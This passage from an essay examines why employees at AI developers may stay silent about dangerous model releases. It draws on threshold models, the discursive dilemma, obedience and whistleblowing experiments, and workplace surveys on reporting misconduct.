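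Who happens to be present can matter just as much. Granovetter imagines drawing groups of 100 at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of the groups contain nobody who will act first, and another 14% contain one person who will, but nobody who will join after just one person has acted. So at most one person acts in more than half of the groups. Two offices of the same company could hold the same views on average and still respond to a dangerous release in opposite ways.

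In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explained where such thresholds might come from. He distinguishes what people privately want from what they say they want. In his model, people gain reputation by siding with a popular position and suffer when they misrepresent their own views. They ignore their effect on the outcome, because one voice among many hardly changes it.

In a simple version for a company, let *x* measure how strongly an employee privately opposes a release, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of colleagues she expects to object openly. Supporting the release in public is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*) to her, and objecting is worth *S* + *x*, so she objects when *x* is greater than 1 − *S*. An employee with *x* = 0.8 therefore stays quiet until she expects more than 20% of her colleagues to object. If everyone at the company has *x* = 0.8 and expects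 nobody to object, they will all publicly support a release they privately oppose.

Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. A chief executive who sincerely believes the staff support him could be making the same mistake.

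Macy and Evtushenko tested how much of this fragility depends on people following their thresholds exactly. They simulated groups of 100 near Granovetter's critical point and gave each person a small chance of acting too early or too late. Without this randomness, only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. With it, almost all of them did within about 25 rounds, because somebody eventually acted before their threshold was met and filled the gap. But in groups of ten, the outcome remained very unpredictable. In this model, bad luck could keep a small internal safety team silent in a situation where a large workforce would speak up.

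The simulation is probably too optimistic about workplaces, because people in it can act, stop and act again without being punished. An engineer who objects before her colleagues are ready may lose her job before they would have joined her.

The basic threshold model also assumes that everybody can see what everybody else does, which Granovetter says is often inappropriate. This assumption usually fails inside a company. Our engineer raised her objection with her manager in private, so it could not have encouraged a colleague whose threshold was 1. Handling complaints confidentially protects the people who make them, but it also keeps others from learning that a colleague shares their objection.

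Employees could avoid this with a letter that stays sealed until enough people have signed. Each person signs on condition that enough others sign to meet her threshold. In the group of 100 where only one person spoke, everyone's condition is met if they all sign, so all 100 can object together without anyone changing their mind. They would need to trust whoever holds the letter.

### When votes on the reasons contradict the vote on the decision

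A group can reach a decision that conflicts with what most of its members believe, even when they all speak openly and all their views count. Suppose a company's rule is to delay a release if the possible harm is both serious and likely. Three reviewers vote.

| | Is the harm serious? | Is it likely? | Delay the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | No | Yes | No |
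| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three reviewers think the harm is serious and two think it is likely, but only reviewer C thinks it is both. If the company has them vote on whether to delay, it proceeds. If it has them vote separately on seriousness and likelihood, and then applies its rule of delaying when a harm is both serious and likely, it delays. Each reviewer has reasoned consistently, but most of them vote against a delay even though a majority accepts each of the two reasons for it.

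Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it to any group that has to decide connected questions, and they call it the discursive dilemma. Their example, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), is an employee-owned firm whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise, even though each condition has a two-to-one majority.

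A release checklist could work the same way. Suppose a company releases a model if most reviewers agree on each of three items: the monitor works, the benefits are large, and any damage is reversible. If each of three reviewers rejects a different item, every item passes two to one, and the company releases a model that all three would have held back. Voting on the reasons was the more cautious procedure in the earlier table but is the less cautious one here, so a company can't ensure safety by always using the same procedure.

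List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, treats all members equally, and settles each question by the pattern of votes on that question, using the same method for every question. A company has to give up one of these requirements, for instance by letting the votes on the reasons override the vote on the decision.

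The paradox disappears for some groups. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting stays consistent if the members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand on one side and all those who say no on the other. This would happen if reviewers differed only in how cautious they were overall. It is less likely when they object for different reasons, as a security specialist and an expert on biological weapons might. Recruiting reviewers with varied expertise, though otherwise sensible, therefore makes the paradox more likely.

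The inconsistency can also build up over months. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that the dilemma will arise for any group that professes purposes. For example, a company's safety board might vote in January never to release a model that can break into strangers' computers undetected, vote in June that its newest model can do so, and vote in September to release that model. A different majority could have carried each vote, so perhaps no member has contradicted herself, even though the company has broken its commitment.

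This model assumes that people give yes-or-no answers and that their votes count equally. The second assumption is less realistic, because in most companies an executive decides. She can still make the same mistake if she only counts how many reviewers recommended a delay. Asking them to estimate the harm and its probability would help. Suppose A puts the harm at 100 units with a probability of 2%, B at 5 units with a probability of 50%, and C at 100 units with a probability of 50%. Their expected harms are 2, 2.5 and 50. If the company delays whenever expected harm exceeds 10, A and B will both vote to proceed, although the average of the three estimates is about 18. The average isn't necessarily right, since C may be badly mistaken, but it would give the executive a reason to resolve the disagreement with C before the release.

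### How objectors become rarer in a growing company

The three models so far have a fixed set of members, but people join and leave organisations. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 object to how it releases its AI models. Each year 30% of the objectors leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. The company doubles in size every year, and 5% of the people it hires are objectors.

| | Staff | Objectors | Share |
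|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| After one year | 2,000 | 197 | 10% |
| After two years | 4,000 | 250 | 6% |

In the first year 60 objectors and 80 others leave, so 860 people remain. The company hires 1,140 more, of whom 57 object. The share of objectors halves, though the company has dismissed nobody for objecting and employs almost as many objectors as before. If the rates stay the same, the share will settle at about 4%.

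Hiring causes more of this decline than departures do. If objectors left at the same 10% rate as everyone else, their share would still fall to about 12% in the first year and 8% in the second. If they left at a 30% rate but made up 20% of new hires, their share would fall only to about 18% in both years. Anyone checking whether a fast-growing company is losing its critics should therefore look at whom it hires as well as who resigns. Hiring can reduce the share of objectors even if the company doesn't screen applicants for their opinions, because people who object strongly may not apply, or interviewers may prefer candidates who seem enthusiastic about the product.

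As the share of objectors falls, those who remain can also go silent. Someone who will speak up only if at least one in ten colleagues does could have done so at the start, but not two years later.

The weakest assumption is that people keep the views they arrived with. New staff may come to accept what their colleagues accept, which would reduce the share of objectors further. But others may become worried once they see the company's models from the inside. If 5% of the other employees came to object during the first year, the share of objectors would be about 14% by the end of that year instead of 10%.

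### Can responsible employees make up a reckless company?

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that an AI developer could act recklessly even if all its employees were decent and wanted it to be careful. They reason that a company can't lose more than everything it has, so in purely financial terms its own bankruptcy is as bad as the end of the world. Suppose releasing a model now carries a 1% chance of destroying the world, and waiting carries a 2% chance of bankrupting the company. Releasing the model now is the better financial choice, although every employee would rather wait.

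The financial part of the argument is sound, and it also applies to disasters that don't end the world. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $100 billion. But companies act through people, and a chief executive would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone else. The argument therefore needs a reason why executives would put the company's finances ahead of their own survival. One possible reason is that investors could replace a cautious executive, or competitors could overtake a cautious company.

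The usual explanations for why the staff go along are that the company pays them well, hires people who won't object, replaces those who refuse, and divides up information so that few people see the whole danger. No one has to plan any of this, because companies that happen to work this way may outcompete the others.

The models apply best to the replacement of people who refuse. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees and can replace up to 50 of them without moving the release date. If 51 refused to work on the release, they would delay it. But an employee who expects only ten others to refuse would expect to lose her job and change nothing if she joined them, so all 1,000 may work on a release they all oppose. Good pay works in a similar way, since people can more easily accept money for taking part when refusing seems pointless.

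Selective hiring and divided information could each make a company reckless, but neither shows it acting against what its staff want. If a company recruits people who are comfortable with the risk, those people don't oppose the release. Employees who never learn of the 1% chance have nothing to object to, though they would object if they knew.

Another reply is that many employees may sincerely believe that their company's survival makes the world safer. A leading developer can argue for good laws and show that certain precautions are cheap. If it went bankrupt, a less careful competitor might take its place. Suppose waiting gives such a competitor a 20% chance of taking the lead, and the competitor would then have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe. Waiting carries a 1.2% risk of catastrophe, so the release, which carries a 1% risk, is safer. If the competitor's chance of causing a catastrophe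 is 4%, the risk from waiting falls to 0.8% and the release is wrong. The two options are equally risky when that chance is 5%.

This reasoning can be correct, and employees who accept it no longer oppose the release. But staff at several companies can use it at once, just as individuals can each make the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. If employees at three developers each believe that their own company is the most careful, at least two of the groups are wrong. If all three companies then release models that each carry an independent 1% risk, the total risk is about 3%, most of which they could have avoided by waiting together.

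The argument's least realistic assumption is probably that everyone wants the same thing. Many employees may have no firm opinion about where their work is leading, and the insiders in Mills's report disagreed among themselves. The argument also risks being impossible to disprove, because if an investigator finds no sign that a company screens out critics, someone can always suggest that it does so in a subtler way.

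A secret ballot would help separate the explanations. If most staff privately want to delay a release they support in public, they are probably waiting for one another, and a sealed letter could help. If most want the release, comparing recent hires with people who have left would show whether the company has been losing its critics. Employees who say a rival would be worse should be able to say how much worse it would have to be, and what evidence would change their minds.

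## Experiments on obedience, shared responsibility and reporting

The formal models rest on assumptions about how people respond to one another. Experimenters have tested how people respond when someone asks them to do harm.

### People expect to refuse more often than they do

In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) had a stern experimenter ask 149 students in Amsterdam to help him recruit for an unethical study. He told each student that he had kept six people in Rome in complete isolation, that all of them had panicked, and that he had carried on when two asked him to stop. He said he now wanted to repeat the study on students, because their brains might be more sensitive. He asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading fellow students to take part, without mentioning the harmful effects. The room where they were to write it contained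 a mailbox and forms from the university's research committee. Anyone who thought the study unethical could report it anonymously by ticking a box.

Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5%) wrote the message and reported nothing, 21 (14.1%) refused to write it, and 14 (9.4%) reported the study. Nine of those 14 had also written the message, so 83% of all participants did what the experimenter asked.

The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Only 3.6% thought they would comply, and 64.5% thought they would report the study. If an AI developer asks its staff whether they would report a dangerous release, their answers will therefore probably be far too optimistic.

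Fear of punishment can't explain much of the silence, because reporting was anonymous and took a few seconds. Some students may not have realised that the forms had anything to do with them. The experimenter noticed that those who refused usually did so early and then lost interest in their surroundings. They may have felt they had done their part by refusing. An engineer who asks to move off a dangerous project could feel the same, and the project would continue without her.

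The students who complied may also have done so because they reasonably expected the committee to stop anything dangerous, since the experimenter had told them it had not yet approved his study. All the participants faced the same request in the same setting, so we can't tell from the experiment which feature of the situation made most of them comply.

Bocchiaro and colleagues measured six personality traits and how much each student valued other people's gains. They found no significant differences between students who complied, those who refused and those who reported. This doesn't show that character is irrelevant, because only 14 people reported and the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers say they would have needed more than 250 participants to look for one properly.

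### What changes when a colleague refuses

The best-known experiments on obedience suggest that one person's refusal can strongly influence others. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants that he was studying how punishment affects learning. An experimenter ordered them to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, with the shocks rising in 30 steps to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but participants heard him demand to be let out.

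*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) compared three versions of an obedience experiment, each with 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area. When the participant was alone with the experimenter, 26 of the 40 continued to 450 volts. In the second version, two actors posed as fellow participants. One walked away from the shock machine after 150 volts and the other after 210, and only 4 of the 40 real participants continued to the end. In the third version, the two actors obeyed throughout, and 29 of the 40 continued to the end, which isn't significantly more than the 26 who did so alone.

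Refusing peers therefore had a much larger effect than obedient ones. Milgram suggests that anyone who would give in to obedient peers had already given in to the experimenter. The refusing peers gave some people the idea of stopping and showed that it was normal. They also showed that it was safe, since nothing bad happened to them. If a company dismisses the first person to object, her colleagues will learn that objecting is unsafe.

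People also underestimated how much they had relied on the example. Of the 36 who refused in the second version, 27 said they would have stopped anyway, but only 14 of the 40 people tested alone did.

Milgram ran many other versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants continued to the maximum shock. Some of the versions differed in ways that resemble the differences between jobs in a company.

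| Situation | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person gives the shocks while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| The participant sits in the same room as the victim | 16 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves after explaining the task | 9 of 40 |
| The victim is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| The participant chooses the level of the shocks | 1 of 40 |

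The variation in which 37 of 40 participants obeyed is the most relevant to a large organisation. These participants saw a peer obey, but they also had an easier role, because someone else pressed the switch. Obedient peers made little difference when participants had to press the switch themselves, so the easier role is the likelier explanation for the high obedience. Most people who work on an AI model are in a similar position, because they write the test software or prepare the data and someone else releases the model.

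Open disagreement between people in charge also weakened obedience. When two experimenters gave conflicting orders, Haslam and colleagues count 4 of 20 participants as continuing to the end, while Scientific American reports that nobody did. A head of research who says in front of staff that a release should wait may therefore make it easier for them to refuse to work on it.

Milgram's results have serious weaknesses. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have doubted that the set-up was real, and that tape recordings show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than his script allowed. Later researchers have tried to avoid the first problem. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) describes a method with real shocks and no cover story, so that participants know what they are doing.

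Other recent experiments have varied the participant's position. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017) tested whether people obey less when they expect to change places with the victim and receive shocks for their own mistakes. Nearly all of them still followed every instruction. Each group had only 20 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but the result is evidence against assuming that people will refuse to do something dangerous once they are in danger themselves. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) suggests that the participant's role can also affect obedience.

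### Obedience or belief in the cause

Milgram's participants may have continued because they believed in what they were doing. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam who led *Meta-Milgram*) argue that people comply when they identify with the cause an authority represents, in this case science. On this view, the participants were willing helpers, and the term "blind obedience" is misleading.

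Interviews with Milgram's participants after the experiment support both readings. One man who obeyed thought the two who quit should have stayed because they "came here for an experiment". Another felt that, with two people gone, he had a special duty to help finish it. But a third said he had wanted to stop and the experimenter "wouldn't let me".

Only one in 40 participants went to the maximum when they chose the shocks themselves, which is a difficulty for Reicher and Haslam's view that participants believed in the research. They could answer that participants had no reason to think the research needed the strongest shock until the experimenter said so. With a colleague, they compared obedience in 15 conditions with outside raters' estimates of how much participants would identify with the experimenter or the victim. This evidence is indirect because the raters were guessing what other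 people had felt decades earlier.

The disagreement affects what a company should do. Protection from retaliation should help if staff go along because they fear their boss. It will do little if they go along because they believe the company's work will benefit the world, and an objector will then do better to argue that the release goes against the company's purpose. AI developers may have many employees who believe this, since people often choose such an employer for its mission.

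### Sharing a decision among eight people

People may also take part in harm without being ordered to or believing in a cause, because others will probably do it anyway. Falk and colleagues, whose theory of this excuse appeared earlier, tested it by offering people €10 to let a mouse die. The mice were healthy and a laboratory would otherwise have killed them, though participants learned this only afterwards. The researchers showed participants a video of mice being gassed, so they knew what they were agreeing to.

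Of the 124 people who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight. Each could take €10, but if even one person in a group did, all eight of the group's mice died. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, and every mouse died. This difference would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.04).

The rule that any one member could approve did more damage than the change in behaviour. If only 46% of people had agreed in the groups too, the chance of all eight members refusing would still have been 0.54⁸, or about 0.7%. A company that lets any one of eight people approve a dangerous step should therefore change that rule before it tries to change how people feel about their responsibility.

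Falk and colleagues also asked group members how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, in which case their own choice would decide the outcome. Those who thought this unlikely were much more willing to take the money. About half of the participants put the chance at more than 10%, but it was about 0.2% given how people actually chose. Many people refused partly because they overestimated their own influence, and more of them would probably have taken the money if their beliefs had been more accurate.

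People might have reported low estimates to excuse a choice they had already made. The researchers checked this in a second experiment, in which participants could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. They asked 87 outsiders, who had no choice to excuse, to estimate the same probability. The outsiders' estimates did not differ significantly from the participants', so the wish to excuse a choice doesn't seem to explain much of why the estimates were low.

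The charity experiment also repeated the main finding. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of €120. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and by less than one point among people deciding alone. Group members had learned before the second choice that their donation was gone, so those who had refused the money knew their refusal had achieved nothing.

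In another version the eight people chose in turn and could see what those before them had done. Once somebody had kept the money, 145 of the 153 people who chose later kept it too. This may not conflict with Milgram's finding that obedient peers made little difference, because his participants could stop giving shocks by refusing, whatever their peers had done. Here, anyone who refused the €10 after someone else had taken it gave up the money and saved nothing.

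Falk and colleagues conclude that organisations should make individuals responsible for decisions. Their results support this within limits, since nearly half of the people who decided alone and knew that their choice would kill the mouse still took €10.

### A reporting system that may have made things worse

Many companies assume that an internal system for reporting misconduct will discourage wrongdoing. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, tested this assumption with 354 students in Jena and Munich. The students played ten rounds in groups of three. In each round, a player could take a safe payment of 100 points or a risky one that normally paid 150. Each risky choice had a 0.3% chance of wiping out the whole group's earnings.

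In one version, players could anonymously report a colleague who made the risky choice. The player who reported lost 10 points, and the colleague then had a 50% chance of losing the 50-point bonus. Players reported only 71 of 651 risky choices. Those who were reported made the risky choice again in the next round 81% of the time, about as often as those who were not.

Players made the risky choice 56% of the time with the system and 42% without it. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the system turned a moral question into a small price that people felt entitled to pay. The evidence for an increase is weaker than their title implies. A difference at least this large would appear about 5% of the time even if the system had no effect (p = 0.054), which just misses the usual standard for significance. The experiment shows that the system failed to reduce misconduct.

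In another version with 60 students, a single report was certain to cut the reported player's earnings for that round to 25 points. Players made the risky choice only 44 times in 600, and their colleagues reported 19 of the 44. Reporting cost as much as before, so people seem to have become more willing to report because it now had consequences. We can't tell whether the size or the certainty of the penalty mattered more, because both changed at once.

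This experiment only loosely resembles a moral objection. The instructions never described the risky choice as wrong, and it endangered the players themselves, whereas our engineer is worried about strangers. She also objects to a decision by her managers, so there may be no guilty colleague to punish. The nearest equivalent to a penalty is probably a delayed release, so the result fits the earlier survey evidence that people stay silent when they expect no effect.

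### Rewards and protection for people who report

Other experimenters have tried to increase reporting directly. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing: Incentives and situational determinants*, found that people were more likely to report misconduct to an authority if they faced a fine for staying silent, received a reward for reporting, or were simply commanded to report. The readiness to follow instructions that was harmful in Milgram's experiments can evidently be useful too, and a company can easily tell staff that they must report certain dangers.

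Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) found in *Motivating Whistleblowers* that financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report lawbreaking that benefits a firm at the public's expense. The rewards did not substantially weaken the motives that come from expecting others' approval or disapproval. This is some evidence against the worry that rewards might drive out better motives, as the weak penalty may have done in Krügel and Uhl's study.

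Rewards suit reports of lawbreaking better than moral objections. A court can establish that a company broke the law and pay the informant out of the fine. If our engineer says that a lawful release is too dangerous, it is unclear who should judge whether she has earned a reward. The company will receive many poor objections if it pays for all of them, and if it waits to see who was right, it will pay only after the harm has occurred.

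Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, found that people reported more misbehaviour when they were protected from retaliation, but the improvements in detection and deterrence that their theory predicted did not appear. Unfounded or less informative reports were only part of the reason. A company that protects its staff and then counts reports could therefore believe it has become safer when its conduct hasn't changed.

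Protecting whistleblowers might also affect how well people work together. In Wallmeier (2023), *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, a manager could embezzle money from a third party while an employee watched, and the two then played a game in which they could earn more by trusting each other. The results suggest that protecting the employee could deter the embezzlement but also damage cooperation between the two. That damage may be acceptable when the third party would otherwise lose money, but managers who are affected by it will probably weigh it differently.

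AI developers often explain a hurried release by pointing to their competitors. *Whistleblowing and competition* (Ioannidis, 2025) tested whether competition between firms reduces whistleblowing and encourages lawbreaking. Whistleblowing fell by an insignificant amount and lawbreaking rose marginally, so the evidence for either effect is weak at best. Participants' behaviour was related to their beliefs but not to their moral judgements, so persuading staff that something is wrong may not be enough to change what they do.

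### How far this applies to a company

The low stakes could distort these results in either direction. An engineer who refuses may lose her salary, her shares and her colleagues' friendship, which should make refusal rarer at work than in the laboratory. But the harm at work may also be far greater, which should make refusal more common. Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9% of their participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if deciding alone, compared with the 46% who killed one.

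Employees also have months to think, while the students in Amsterdam had about ten minutes. With more time, our engineer could check her results and find out whether colleagues agree. But time doesn't always help. In Krügel and Uhl's groups with the weak reporting system, the share of risky choices rose from 42% in the first round to 71% in the last. Players who began with the safe option increasingly abandoned it as they watched others take the bonus.

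Except in Milgram's experiments, most participants were students. Training and codes of conduct may make professionals readier to object. Professionals may also be more committed to their work than a random group of students would be to an experiment, because they and their employers chose each other.

The experiments are also morally simpler, because everyone could see that a mouse would die, while staff at an AI developer disagree about whether a release would hurt anyone. We can therefore learn more from laboratory results about why people don't act on an objection than about why they never form one. We can learn almost nothing about how executives weigh objections, because an actor or a computer program following fixed rules usually took the role of the person in charge.

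A company could test some of these findings on its own staff. It could tell reviewers that some practice reports contain planted faults and randomly assign each report either to be approved by eight reviewers together or to have each of the eight answer by name for one risk. If reviewers caught more faults under the second arrangement, the company would have evidence from its own staff for using it on real releases.

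## Surveys, interviews and company data on speaking up

Researchers have to ask employees or look at company records to find out how many speak up at work and what happens to them afterwards, because experiments can't measure either.

### What people keep from their bosses

Milliken and colleagues asked their 40 interviewees about particular times they had kept silent, and also whether they generally felt comfortable raising problems with their bosses. About half did, 23% definitely did not, and 27% could speak only to certain people or on certain issues. Most of this last group could raise problems with a particular task but not broader concerns about the organisation. If our engineer were in their position, she could easily report that the monitor had missed an intrusion, but she would struggle to say that the company shouldn't release the model.

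People feared a bad reputation because it would damage relationships they valued. One man who had questioned some policies heard that he was becoming a troublemaker. He couldn't afford to risk his job, so he said he became a "yes man". Milliken and colleagues argue that people whose relationships are damaged can also lose influence at work. If so, someone may keep quiet about one decision so that colleagues will listen to her about the next, which is Thomson's effectiveness trap.

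In Frances Milliken and Elizabeth Morrison's research on employee silence, the belief that speaking up would change nothing ranked third among the reasons interviewees gave for staying silent. The 1981 survey of US federal employees had suggested that futility mattered more than fear. But its respondents described what they would consider before reporting, while the interviewees were explaining times they remembered staying silent.

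Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, they found that feeling powerless plays a key role in employees' silence. An employee might feel powerless because her boss could punish her or because he wouldn't listen, so this finding fits both explanations.

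### How often people report misconduct

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), which helps companies run ethics programmes, surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. According to ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), 65% of employees in the median country had observed at least one of 26 kinds of misconduct in the past year. Of those, 72% had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation.

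In a workforce of 100 people, these figures would mean that 65 saw misconduct. About 47 of them reported it and the other 18 did not. About 22 of those who reported it felt that someone had retaliated against them. These numbers are approximate because each figure is a separate median across countries.

The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) describes a survey of over 12,000 employees in 16 countries by the Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute. In that survey, 25% said they had been aware of misconduct in the past year, up from 18% in 2021. ECI's figure is much higher, perhaps partly because it asked about 26 specific kinds of misconduct, which could remind people of incidents they had forgotten.

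The surveys also give different rates of silence among employees who witness misconduct. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on over 1.2 million responses from staff at 98 companies, found that half of these witnesses did not report what they saw. In ECI's survey, only 28% stayed silent. Ethisphere's larger sample doesn't make its figure more reliable for companies in general, because all the responses come from those 98 companies. It seems safe to say that silence is common, but not to give a precise rate.

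These figures also don't measure moral objections directly. ECI counted acts that employees thought violated the law or their organisation's standards. Our engineer's company might violate neither by releasing its model, and then her silence wouldn't count. People are probably quieter about lawful conduct than about misconduct, because they have no rule to point to.

Senior people keep quiet too. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 43% of board members said that in the last two years they had chosen not to report concerns about misconduct, compared with 19% of employees. These percentages include people who had no concerns, so the gap may exist simply because board members see more misconduct. Even so, a company can't assume that a concern will be heard once it reaches someone powerful.

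A third of American workers fear negative consequences if they report misconduct, according to Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), which describes a survey of more than 1,000 people. Outten & Golden is a law firm with a whistleblower practice, and ECI promotes ethics programmes, so both stand to gain something from alarming results.

In separate comments, Outten & Golden cites a finding that 59% of people who would not report misconduct gave fear of retaliation as a reason. The other 41% must have had different reasons, which a ban on retaliation wouldn't address. The firm adds that more than a fifth of employees who know about their employer's anti-retaliation policy doubt that the employer will enforce it.

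### What happens to people who report

ECI's figure of 46% measures what employees believed had happened to them, so the true figure could be lower or higher. One employee might blame her report for a bad appraisal she would have received anyway. Another might never learn that her boss kept her off a promotion list because she had reported him.

A company could check for retaliation by comparing the pay, appraisals and assignments of people who reported with those of similar colleagues who didn't. ECI says its earlier research found that the first retaliation comes within three weeks of a report, and that further retaliation generally follows over the next year or longer. A company that checks only once, a month after the report, would probably miss much of it.

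Surveys of current staff can also miss the people who suffered most, because some of them have left. Suppose 200 employees speak up and 100 of them suffer retaliation. If 50 of those 100 leave, along with 10 of the others, 140 remain, of whom 50 suffered retaliation. A survey of current staff would then put the retaliation rate at 36%, although the true rate was 50%. To avoid this error, the company would have to survey former employees as well.

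Some of the harm people suffer for reporting misconduct comes from colleagues. Sommerfeldt (2021), in *Who Gets Stitches?*, asked participants to imagine working for a landscaping company where one co-worker had reported another for misconduct. Participants were less willing to cooperate with the whistleblower than with a co-worker who had seen and reported nothing, and even less willing if the whistleblower had received a $300 reward. When they didn't know who had made the report, they became less willing to cooperate with everyone.

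People may treat real colleagues differently from imaginary ones. But the experiment suggests that a policy aimed at managers would leave part of the penalty for whistleblowing in place, and that hiding the whistleblower's identity could spread this penalty across the whole team.

### Why few reports can mean safety or fear

The number of reports a company receives is the number of people who see a problem multiplied by the share of them who report it. Executives normally see only the number of reports.

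Suppose two AI developers each receive 40 reports a year. At the first, 50 people saw a problem and 80% reported it. At the second, 200 people saw a problem and 20% reported it. An executive's chart of report counts would show no difference between the companies, even though four times as many people saw problems at the second. If the second company raises its reporting rate to 40%, its count will double to 80 and it will look more dangerous, when it has only become better informed. A confidential survey of what staff had seen would reveal the difference between the two companies.

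The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied records from a provider of internal reporting systems to US companies. Companies that received more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. We would expect this if staff report more when they trust the system, and managers then fix problems before anyone sues.

The correlation doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A well-run company may encourage its staff to speak up and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons, such as better lawyers or safer products. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of harm when the harmful conduct is legal. Still, the result is good evidence against rewarding managers for receiving few reports, since they could earn the reward by discouraging reporting.

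When internal reporting fails, employees sometimes expose wrongdoing to outsiders. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied who brought to light the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the stock-market regulator did. Their share was higher in healthcare, where the US government can pay informants part of the money it recovers. This is consistent with the experiments in which rewards increased reporting.

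That 17% doesn't cover frauds that nobody exposed or that employees quietly stopped from within. Evidence of fraud is also easier to act on than most moral objections, because an outsider who receives it already knows that fraud is wrong.

### Ethics staff without authority

Staff who work on AI ethics at technology companies often object to things that are legal. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done this work. The interviewees' main concerns included fairness and privacy, so their experience may differ from that of people who test models for dangerous abilities.

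The interviewees met little open hostility. Product teams often welcomed their suggestions but then said they had no time before the launch. Ali and colleagues conclude that policies, practices and outcomes had become decoupled, and identify three main obstacles.

Product managers controlled the schedule and much of the money. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to defend his team if it got in the way of someone's launch.

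Companies also judged people by measures such as revenue and monthly users. One intern had to look for proof that a company would lose more money by leaving its product unchanged than by slowing the spread of harmful content, but he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers asked the ethics staff what score a model had to reach to count as fair, a question that often had no clear answer.

The third obstacle was frequent reorganisation. The same intern had three bosses during a three-month internship. Ethics staff with no formal authority rely on colleagues they have persuaded, so each reorganisation can unintentionally undo months of work.

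One director told the interviewer that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. His answer shows how an executive can take a lack of internal reports to mean that there is no problem. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their own company.

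Objecting wasn't part of the normal process, so the people who objected took the risk themselves. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Others said the burden fell most heavily on people from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak.

The interviews may give too bleak a picture if people with grievances were more willing to talk. They may also miss the worst cases. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. The interviews do show convincingly how an ethics team can fail even when nobody opposes it openly.

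### Assumptions that make objections hard to state

Some obstacles are harder to see because nearly everyone in the company accepts them. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for the people responsible for ethics across a technology company. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) summarises the three assumptions ethics owners kept running into.

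One is that technology can solve every problem. This belief leads people to treat an ethical problem as a flaw in the product. But many of the hardest social harms, Moss points out, come from products that work exactly as intended, so an engineer can't report them as bugs.

The second is that the market decides which ideas are good, so ethics staff have to present their proposals in commercial terms. The third is meritocracy, the belief that people owe their wealth and power to their own ability. Moss says this belief can be used to dismiss criticism, or to make ethics a matter for individuals and so spare the institution from blame.

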